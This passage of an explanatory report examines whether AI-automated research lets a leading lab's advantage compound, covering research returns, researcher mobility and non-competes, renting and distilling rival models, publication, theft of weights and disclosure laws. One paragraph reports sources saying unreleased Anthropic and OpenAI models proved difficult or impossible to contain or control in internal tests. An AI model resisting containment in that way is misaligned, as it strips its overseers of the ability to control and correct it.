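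Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

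These figures give a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

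His model doesn't include experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration. It also never reaches full automation, because a small share of tasks always needs people. That makes it a better guide to the next few years than to the situation Chan, Winter and colleagues describe.

### The return for one lab

All these returns are estimated from the combined progress of many organisations. The threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues use comes from models by many developers, who could build on one another's published methods. They measure research effort by the growth in leading labs' staff and in the world's stock of chips. Tadepalli infers efficiency partly from the falling prices of models that anyone can download, and compares it with staff growth at frontier labs. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting everyone who published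 in a given area.

Whether a lab's lead reinforces itself depends on how much its algorithms improve when only that lab does more research. None of these papers estimates this return. It is probably lower than the field-wide return, but how much lower depends on what other organisations contributed.

Outsiders may have done the same kind of research as the lab, so that their effort added to its own. Suppose the lab supplied 30 per cent of the combined effort, λ and β are both 1, and the others stop sharing. The lab then has only 30 per cent of the earlier effort, but the whole field's past research has already made new ideas hard to find. Its algorithms, which had been improving threefold a year, would at first improve only 1.4-fold a year. The long-run return would be unchanged, but AI researchers would have to raise the lab's effort 3.3-fold just to restore the old pace.

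Alternatively, outsiders may have supplied ideas that the lab wouldn't have found however much it spent. Suppose that when every organisation increases its effort by 1 per cent, each lab's algorithms improve by 1 per cent, of which 0.3 comes from its own work and 0.7 from everyone else's. The field-wide return is 1, but a lab that increases its effort while others don't gets a return of only 0.3. A lead would then reinforce itself only if each ECI point raised research effort by more than 51 per cent, up from 15 per cent. Even at Cunningham and colleagues' rough value for s, a lab with twice its rival's compute would end up with algorithms only about 1.3 times as good, instead of 5.3 times.

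The field-wide figure might also be too low for a single lab. If ten labs make the same discovery separately, the field gets one advance from ten efforts, and a lab that coordinates its own researchers can avoid some of that duplication. Estimates from public models also miss improvements that a lab uses internally and hasn't released. But we can't tell from the public record whether these effects outweigh the loss of outside ideas.

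### Experiments that labs could run

Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. Varying labour would be expensive with people but cheaper with agents. In the equal-weights formula, a team with ten times the agent labour and the same experiments would get 1.8 times as much research done if σ is 0.5, 3.2 times as much if σ is 1, and 4.6 times as much if σ is 2.5. Differences of that size should be detectable. Repeating the test for larger target models would show whether the need for experiments grows with model size, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

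A second trial could measure how much a more capable model adds to research by giving similar teams different models and comparing the research they complete, not the code they write. The effect of a one-point difference in ECI would be hard to detect, but over five points, gains of 15 per cent per point would compound to a doubling, and gains of 9 per cent to about a 1.5-fold increase. Labs could also measure algorithmic efficiency at several scales, including the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability, the quantity that matters most in Tadepalli's simulations.

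Measuring the return for a single lab would require a different kind of test. A lab could record whether each improvement it adopts came from its own staff and agents or from outside. It could also bar some teams from using papers and rival models released after a certain date, and measure how far they fell behind the others over several months. Those teams would need AI researchers trained only on material from before that date, since a newer model could pass on outside ideas it had learned in training.

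## What leaves a lab when people do, and what changes with fewer people

A lab that wants another lab's methods can hire someone who helped develop them. Much of what that person knows never appears in a paper. In an article about their paper *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2023), the economists Reinmuth and Rockall point out that inventors know how a system works, which ideas colleagues have abandoned and what might work better next time. At an AI lab, this could include which settings keep a large training run stable, or that a promising trick stopped working above a certain model size. Such knowledge saves compute. If a lab used a thousand chips for a month to find out that an idea fails at scale, a rival that hires someone who was there can skip the experiment.

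### Job-hopping in Silicon Valley

Employers can require people to keep secrets after they leave, but it is hard to tell a secret from experience. *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2003) summarises the legal scholar Ronald Gilson's argument that trade-secret law does little to stop knowledge from leaving with employees, because what they learn on the job becomes part of their skill. Gilson thought only a non-compete agreement, which bars someone from working for competitors for a time, could prevent this. A rule dating from the 1870s stops employers from enforcing such agreements in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

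In 1999, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut looked for traces of this knowledge in patents. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations roughly show who learned from whom. The researchers followed 438 holders of major semiconductor patents and found that these engineers changed firms more often in Northern California than elsewhere. Knowledge tended to stay within certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and engineers' moves between firms helped explain how it spread locally. However, firms often hire people in fields they already plan to enter, so some of the later citations might have appeared without those hires.

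In a 2005 version of their paper, Fallick and colleagues tested whether people in Silicon Valley changed jobs unusually often. They used a US government survey that asks people each month whether they still work for the same employer. The sample covered college-educated men in 20 metropolitan areas with computer clusters, from 1994 to 2001. In the computer industry, 1.95 per cent changed employers in an average month, and living in Silicon Valley added 0.8 percentage points. Other computer clusters in California had similarly high rates. Outside the computer industry, men in Silicon Valley changed jobs about as often as men elsewhere.

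These results fit Gilson's explanation only loosely. When Fallick and colleagues counted only moves from one computer firm to another, the high rate appeared in Silicon Valley but not in the rest of California. They also couldn't rule out that Massachusetts, where courts do enforce non-competes, had the same rate as California. And the survey didn't record what people took with them when they moved.

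### When states made it harder to move

Changes in state law offer a better test, because they affect whether people can move but don't depend on which firm wants to hire whom. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, recorded such changes in all 50 US states from 1991 to 2014. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce, the number of patents there, weighted by later citations, fell by 16 to 18 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Patenting fell most in the technologies where inventors' mobility fell most, and the effect was twice as large for patents that drew on other firms' work as for those that didn't.

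Reinmuth and Rockall used a different record of legal changes and found that a typical tightening reduced corporate patenting by about 14 per cent within five years. The share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31 per cent. Patenting fell by 32 per cent in young fields, including much of software, and by 13 per cent in older ones. Firms cited their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less.

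Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement led listed companies to invest more in research and other intangible assets, but they patented less. A firm that expects to keep its staff has more reason to fund research, but it also has fewer discoveries from other firms to build on.

Replacing researchers with AI resembles a non-compete that nobody can break, since an AI researcher never resigns. If the comparison holds, labs would invest more in their own research and learn less from one another. The percentages don't carry over, though, because a non-compete restricts a given supply of inventors, while automation greatly increases the supply of researchers. Patents are also a poor record of what AI labs learn, since labs keep many of their methods secret. Both teams of economists checked whether firms had simply switched from patents to secrecy and found little sign of it, but Johnson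 and colleagues cite a 2022 study of California that did find firms substituting one for the other.

### A lab as its own Silicon Valley

Fallick and colleagues' 2003 draft includes a small model of what firms gain when ideas spread. The quality of each firm's design is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. A firm that has only its own design gets half the maximum on average. If n firms try independently and all of them can use the best result, the expected quality is

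n / (n + 1) × maximum

With ten firms, that is 91 per cent of the maximum. The gain is largest where nobody knows in advance which approach will work, as is often the case in AI research.

But a lab with many AI researchers can make ten attempts by itself, and if they were independent, it would get the same 91 per cent without hearing from its rivals. Copies of one model tend to repeat one another, however. If ten attempts amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones, as in the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, the formula would give 74 per cent. The lab would also need enough compute to test every attempt, whereas ten firms would each run their own tests. On these assumptions, if people stopped bringing ideas from elsewhere, an automated lab would lose less than a human-run one, and a lab with plenty of chips would lose least.

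### Raids, new labs and lawsuits

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure key researchers from rivals. It also quotes Tom Davidson's guess that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations number only in the "double digits". If he is right, a single departure can matter a lot. But the bonuses also pay for talent that would be valuable whatever the researcher had worked on before, so their size doesn't show how much the old employer's secrets are worth. In April 2026, Epoch AI still regarded the results of Meta's hiring spree as an open question.

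Job moves can help the lab that is ahead as well as the one behind. Researchers move from labs with a lot of compute to labs with less, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but they also move the other way. Epoch AI says that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. It doubts that a lab could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute with everything it learns from other labs, through staff or otherwise.

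Some people who leave a lab start their own. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with several former colleagues. These founders bring know-how that took their old employer years to build, but they can't bring its chips. So the more a lab's progress depends on compute, the less a new lab gains from experienced founders alone.

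Companies have sued to limit the harm when employees leave with trade secrets. Lawyers attribute these suits to fierce competition for AI engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI technology, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later it also sued OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI wanted information about Grok's development and advanced training techniques (Konduparty, 2026). OpenAI denied this and said that Li had never worked there.

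Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again with new allegations, and Lin dismissed the case for good in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, and that treating it as an attempt to obtain secrets could expose any employer to a lawsuit. The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in her law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, said that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets, and that suspicious timing and even downloaded files would not be enough by themselves.

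The ruling leaves a lab free to hire a rival's researchers and discuss their past work with them. The other prominent dispute has little to do with algorithms: Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over confidential information about consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. Law360 later reported Apple's allegation that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. OpenAI countersued in November, as Hines (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*. These cases are a poor guide to how much know-how is moving, because companies may sue more often either when more secrets leak or when they become more protective.

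### More people so far

Automation has not yet left the leading labs with fewer people. In 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reported that both had thousands of full-time staff by 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grew 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Counts based on press reports give a somewhat lower rate for OpenAI, 1.7-fold, and a higher one for Anthropic, 3-fold.

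These figures include staff who do no research, so a lab's headcount could keep growing as it hired salespeople, even while its research teams shrank. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* warns that many OpenAI employees work in support roles, and that Google employees in similar roles may not be counted as AI staff. None of the figures covers the summer of 2026, when labs' use of agents rose steeply.

Fast growth also brings ideas in, because some of the new staff come from rivals. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its people at the end of the year are new, and if it grows 2.4-fold, at least 58 per cent are. If automating research allowed the lab to stop hiring, most of this inflow would end, even if the lab added no secrecy rules and people elsewhere were as keen to move as before.

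### From heads to files

Each person may also come to hold a smaller share of what the lab knows. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to make about a thousand environments for training models by trial and error, far more than he could have built himself. He could explain the method to a new employer but couldn't recreate the environments from memory.

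New staff can also learn from AI systems what they would once have learned from colleagues. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication in which new data scientists give Claude Code their team's entire codebase, and Claude finds the relevant notes and explains how the data pipelines depend on one another. OpenAI's empty office hours also suggest that staff pass on less know-how in conversation. A researcher who moves to a rival lab has less to share if they no longer hear about other teams' broken experiments.

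Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, it will produce fewer results that people can read, and people will have less time to review them. An agent might run 500 trials overnight and leave a full log, but its supervisor might read only a one-page summary. If the lab then trains its next model on those logs, some of the know-how ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The lab's staff could benefit from that knowledge every day without being able to write it down.

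This shift strengthens a lab's legal position. Gilson pointed out that nobody can separate a secret from an engineer's experience, but a log is a file, so the lab can decide who may open it, record who copied it and describe it precisely to a court. A person who copies the log and then joins a rival may be liable. The rival isn't liable unless someone can show that it received and used the contents.

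Staff who work through AI systems are also easier to monitor. In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleged that a senior engineer had used a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to a rival. Dorsia says he ignored Claude's warnings against taking confidential information, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. Dorsia isn't an AI lab, but researchers at the labs now do much of their work through similar tools, which can keep similar records.

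There is little public evidence about who may see what inside the labs. OpenAI restricted Astra in response to possible cyber capabilities, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment kept data from outsiders. Neither shows how many of a lab's own employees can read its agents' logs, or whether that number is falling.

### Fewer leavers who each know more

A lab with fewer researchers won't necessarily leak less. To see why, let each person who leaves for a rival know a random fraction f of the lab's unpublished findings. If m people leave, the share of findings that at least one of them knows is

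1 − (1 − f)^m

The table begins with an invented lab that has 1,000 researchers and loses 5 per cent of them to rivals each year.

| Research staff | Leavers per year | Share of findings each knows | Share that at least one leaver knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 200 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 200 | 10 | 25% | 94% |

Cutting the staff to a fifth has about the same effect as cutting what each person knows to a fifth, and doing both nearly stops findings from reaching rivals through people who leave. But if the 200 people who remain each supervise so many agents that they know a quarter of the findings, ten leavers take as much with them as fifty did before. These totals are for all rivals combined. If the fifty leavers in the first row were divided evenly among five rivals, each rival would learn about 40 per cent of the findings.

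The last row may be more accurate than the one above it, at least for a while. People still decide which results to pursue, and current models seem weak at ranking their own proposals. The remaining staff may therefore know what a rival would find hardest to get from its own AI researchers, such as which few of a thousand results mattered. If models become better than people at judging this, a departing researcher will be less useful to a rival.

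Someone planning to leave can also prepare much better than before. With access to the logs, they could ask an agent for a two-page summary of every approach that failed in the past year and memorise it. They would take no files, and the lab would face Gilson's problem again. The lab might notice the request, but supervisors ask for such summaries as part of their normal work.

The lab could limit this by letting each person and each agent see only part of the record. That would slow its research, because teams that can't read about each other's failures may spend compute repeating them. How much secrecy is worthwhile depends on how close rivals are. A lab gains little from hiding methods from its own staff if it expects rivals to find the same methods within weeks.

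When AI systems do the research, a rich lab loses one way to catch up, which is hiring another lab's researchers. Meta could try to buy years of experience by hiring the people who had it. If the experience is in another lab's logs and internal models, a lab can spend the same money on chips, but it then has to use them to repeat the experiments.

### How to tell whether the channel is closing

The most direct test is whether labs still adopt a method sooner when they hire someone who has worked on it. Researchers could list important methods, find out when each lab first used them, and compare labs that had made such hires with labs that hadn't. If hiring labs now take four months to adopt a method and the others take ten, new hires are bringing useful knowledge. If both groups later take ten months, new hires no longer bring much that helps. If both take four, methods are spreading quickly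 by other routes. Employment histories are often public, but labs would have to supply the dates on which they adopted unpublished methods.

The test has the same weakness as studies of patent citations. A lab that hires an expert on a method probably meant to use the method anyway. Economists got around this by using changes in state law, and investigators could use changes in a lab's own rules the same way. If a lab restricted access to the logs of some projects but not others, investigators could compare how soon rivals matched the two groups, provided the lab hadn't restricted only its most valuable work.

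If researchers from a leading lab carry valuable secrets, rivals should pay them more than equally able people from elsewhere. A shrinking premium would suggest that leavers have less to bring, while a rising premium paid to fewer people would fit the last row of the table. Total pay isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because labs may also pay more for people who are good at directing agents, whatever they learned in their last job.

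## What still spreads through models, publications and theft

A lab can learn from a rival without hiring anyone who worked there. It can rent the rival's models, train its own models on their outputs, read the rival's papers or steal its files. Sometimes it only needs to hear that something worked. The benefit depends on the route. A copied capability lets the lab's model do what the rival's model can already do, and goes out of date as the rival's models improve. A method is usually more useful because the lab can build on it.

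### Renting the leader's AI researchers

If AI systems do most of the research, a lab that sells access to its best model lets rivals use that model for their own research. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this could erase the lab's lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and would have the better model without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8.

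The rival would still need its own chips, training data and code, and renting GPT-8 wouldn't give it OpenAI's records of failed experiments. OpenAI would also have had GPT-8 first, and labs can release models gradually. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it released the model to selected organisations first, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. Mink adds that a lab's staff can use their early access to learn how to assign work to the model and when to step in, which customers then have to learn for themselves.

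Even with such a delay, a rival can remove most of the disadvantage of having weaker models by renting the leader's. Suppose the research that an AI agent can do in an hour doubles with each year of progress. A rival whose models are a year behind gets half as much research from each agent-hour as the leader. If it can rent the leader's model two months after the leader starts using it, it gets 89 per cent as much (2^(−2/12)). It is still limited by how many agent-hours it can afford.

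Renting agents also makes a lab's progress depend less on its own chips, since the agents run on the seller's. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI notes that a lab with more money than chips has few other ways to get more compute. But the lab still needs chips for the agents' experiments.

Whitfill also asked whether OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors. Labs' terms of use restrict using their models to build competing ones, but a rival's request for help with code looks much like anyone else's. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the US security agencies NSA,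 CISA and FBI.

Withholding the model would be more reliable. A lab could keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker model, a narrower one, or finished products made by the best model. It could also cap each customer's usage. If automated research takes far more agent-hours than ordinary work, this cap would hamper a rival lab much more than it would most customers.

### The debate about internal-only models

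By late 2026, staff at the two leading labs were discussing this kind of restriction, mainly for safety reasons. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

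One proposal was to sell products for fields such as science, mathematics and business without giving customers general access to the models behind them. A rival lab might use a mathematics product to prove theorems, but it couldn't use the product to work on training code. The rival would lose the same access whether the seller's motive was safety or commercial advantage.

Neither company had announced such a policy. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

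Withholding its best model could lose a lab a lot of revenue, which helps pay for chips. In February 2026, Lambert thought no leading lab would soon risk giving up API access. Withholding a model would also achieve little if other labs kept selling theirs. If OpenAI withheld its best model while Anthropic sold one three months behind it, a follower could still rent AI researchers only three months behind OpenAI's.

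### Training on another model's answers

A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which researchers call distillation. The rival sends the stronger model many tasks, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, throws out the poor ones and trains its model to imitate the rest.

DeepSeek did this with its own reasoning model, R1. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples from R1, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

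| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the numbers in the network that the model uses for each token. The smallest model keeps 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. A lab with only enough chips to train small models therefore gets less from the same teacher model.

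How much compute distillation saves also depends on the test. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found little. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time, though GPT-5-mini does much worse on some tests. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

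Labs can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Before this training, the model scored under 1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent when the training also included the reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11 per cent after training on questions and answers alone, and including the reasoning added only one to five points. Summaries of the reasoning still helped, though less than the full version, so a lab that shows customers only summaries makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

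### How much copying goes on, and what it is worth

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. These took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026, at about 640,000 a day.

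Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the worked examples used to train Olmo 3. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next model, though DeepSeek used only a little over five times as many examples to distil R1.

The three US agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. IFP, a US think tank, cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, seven months of progress amounts to about a fourfold gain in effective compute. That is consistent with Ho's several-fold saving, but US companies' interest in restrictions on their rivals may have influenced the estimate.

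Others think the benefit is smaller, because imitation mainly helps a model get started on later training. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at tasks. For that, the lab has to build good tasks and reliable scoring, and run the training itself. DeepSeek's R1 paper had already shown that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, a lab that also trains on other models' outputs.

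Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a lab that relies more on reinforcement learning needs more chips of its own. Lambert judged in August 2026 that distillation was becoming less important for this reason (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). He also noted that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and that a smaller, unexpected one may work better.

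The think tank CNAS takes the opposite view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), partly because it defines distillation more broadly, to include using US models to write training tasks, clean data and grade a model's attempts. Grading is part of reinforcement learning, so outside models can help there too. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade, but Lambert thinks the amounts were too small to matter much and that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders.

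CNAS also argues that successful companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot. To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same large model twice, once with the copied data and once without it, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

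Even the basic facts are disputed. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert had thought Fable 5 came out too late to make a difference. The agencies may have had better information, but their chronology isn't always reliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, though both came out after that period.

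### Behaviour without the research behind it

Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not the research that produced it. A student model trained on Claude's answers might learn how Claude finds a bug, but those answers don't show which training tasks Anthropic used or which approaches it abandoned. When Anthropic releases a better model, the lab that distilled Claude has to copy again or do its own research to keep up.

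The distinction becomes less sharp once models do research. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that copying a better model gives a developer a better starting point for building the next one. If the copied skills include running experiments, the developer gets more research from its own chips. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has improved its model by copying, others in China can train on that model's outputs.

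If US labs kept their best models internal, followers would gain less from copying, but they could still copy the weaker models on sale. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback for labs that have come to rely on copying, and expects independent labs to suffer more than large technology companies.

### News that something works

A lab may avoid a research direction because success is unlikely. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. At a 10 per cent chance of success, its expected value is $5 million, so the lab doesn't try. If a rival's announcement raises the chance to 60 per cent, the expected value is $30 million, and the project becomes worthwhile even though the lab has learned nothing about how to do it.

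OpenAI's o1 had this effect on work on reasoning models. Ho reports hearsay that Anthropic built its own version within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so the real delay would have been longer. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, but its figure for o1 is speculative.

RoseTTAFold, an academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2, shows that a competent team can reproduce much of a system's performance from an outline of its method. The academics knew the general design of Google DeepMind's system but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. After seven months, their system scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match the real ones, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that they used about half as much training compute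 as DeepMind. DeepMind published the missing details on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

Such news can also spread when a lab keeps its model private. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Rivals now know that a model can help with such a proof.

But an improvement that cuts the compute needed for training by 20 per cent doesn't show rivals what to look for the way a spectacular new ability can. If automated research mostly produces many small savings like this, a leader could pull ahead without giving rivals that clue.

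### Papers and open weights

Publication spreads methods most directly, but the leading labs now publish much less. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training recipe and details of its data. In 2022, Google published detailed findings on how performance depends on training compute, data and model design. By 2026, frontier labs had stopped reporting even the number of parameters in their models, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index.

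Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that a broader measure also fell, an index that scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Part of the decline may come from changes to the questions and the addition of four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Some of the information the index covers, such as energy use, would help a rival very little, but the report also found the whole industry opaque about training data and training compute, where disclosure would be very useful to a rival.

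The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish more open research because frontier companies were publishing less. But academics can rarely test an idea at the scale of a commercial training run, so they can't easily replace what the labs no longer publish.

Companies that publish a model's weights let anyone run the model, train it further and examine its design. The weights don't show what data the developer used, how it scored the model's attempts or what it tried without success. Stanford HAI found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were quite opaque despite releasing weights. Rivals learn more about methods when a detailed paper comes with the weights, as with DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3's developers also released their training data and recipes. According to the AI Index, a later version, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matched xAI's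 Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

Companies also change their minds about releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning a closed release, with open versions to follow eventually. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

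Automation makes each paper more useful, because an automated researcher can read it and start testing the method the same day. A lab with more chips can test more papers, so it may gain more from public research than a smaller lab that reads the same ones. Automation could also reduce the supply of papers, because human researchers often want to publish, and a lab that employs fewer of them will face less pressure to allow it.

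### Stolen models and records

Theft could give a rival what the leader has decided not to release. IFP believes that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. In testimony to a US Senate committee in April, Helen Toner (2026) also warned that US AI companies were vulnerable to cyber intrusions and insiders. She listed these among several ways besides distillation that advances could spread, and stressed that Chinese researchers are innovative themselves.

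Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the seller's limits. IFP expects a model able to do all AI research would be a priority for foreign adversaries, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models. Stolen code and research logs would also be valuable, since they contain methods and records of what failed. As more of a lab's know-how moves from people into files, a thief could take more of it at once.

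A rival that stole all the leader's weights, code and logs still wouldn't have the leader's chips. Suppose the rival had half the leader's compute and could use everything it stole immediately. In the two-lab model from earlier, the labs' algorithms would be equally good just after the theft, but the leader's would then improve at twice the percentage rate. If feedback were below the threshold for a self-reinforcing lead, the gap would gradually return to its old size. If feedback were above the threshold, the gap would keep growing unless the rival could steal again.

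A leading lab can afford better security. IFP cites RAND estimates of $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale data centre with very strong protection for running models, while frontier labs' largest data centres will soon cost tens of billions. Slower research may be a bigger drawback than the expense, if the lab also restricts what its own teams and agents can see.

### What disclosure rules would reveal

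Governments could require labs to disclose more, and some of those disclosures might help rivals. In August 2026, IFP proposed that labs publish information on the science of AI, their models' ability to do AI research, how far they have automated that research, how they manage the risks, and how they intend their models to behave. It recommended legal requirements only for risk management, incidents and intended behaviour. Disclosing the rest, including nearly everything a competitor would want, would be voluntary.

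Existing laws reveal little about methods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their approach to managing risk, including for models they use internally, but require nothing specific to automated research. Congress is considering two more bills, neither of which would give a rival a training recipe. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially speed up AI research.

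The voluntary part could be more useful to competitors. IFP wants labs to publish how much models improve with more reinforcement learning, and the best way to divide compute between that and pre-training. A lab that knew both could skip many expensive experiments. IFP argues that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand these industry-wide findings already, so publication wouldn't change the balance between them. But it says people outside the companies understand the effects of reinforcement learning poorly. Publication might therefore help smaller labs catch up with the leading group without much changing the gaps within that group.

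Outside audits needn't spread a lab's methods, because an auditor can see confidential records and publish only conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked roughly this way.

### Who learns from whom

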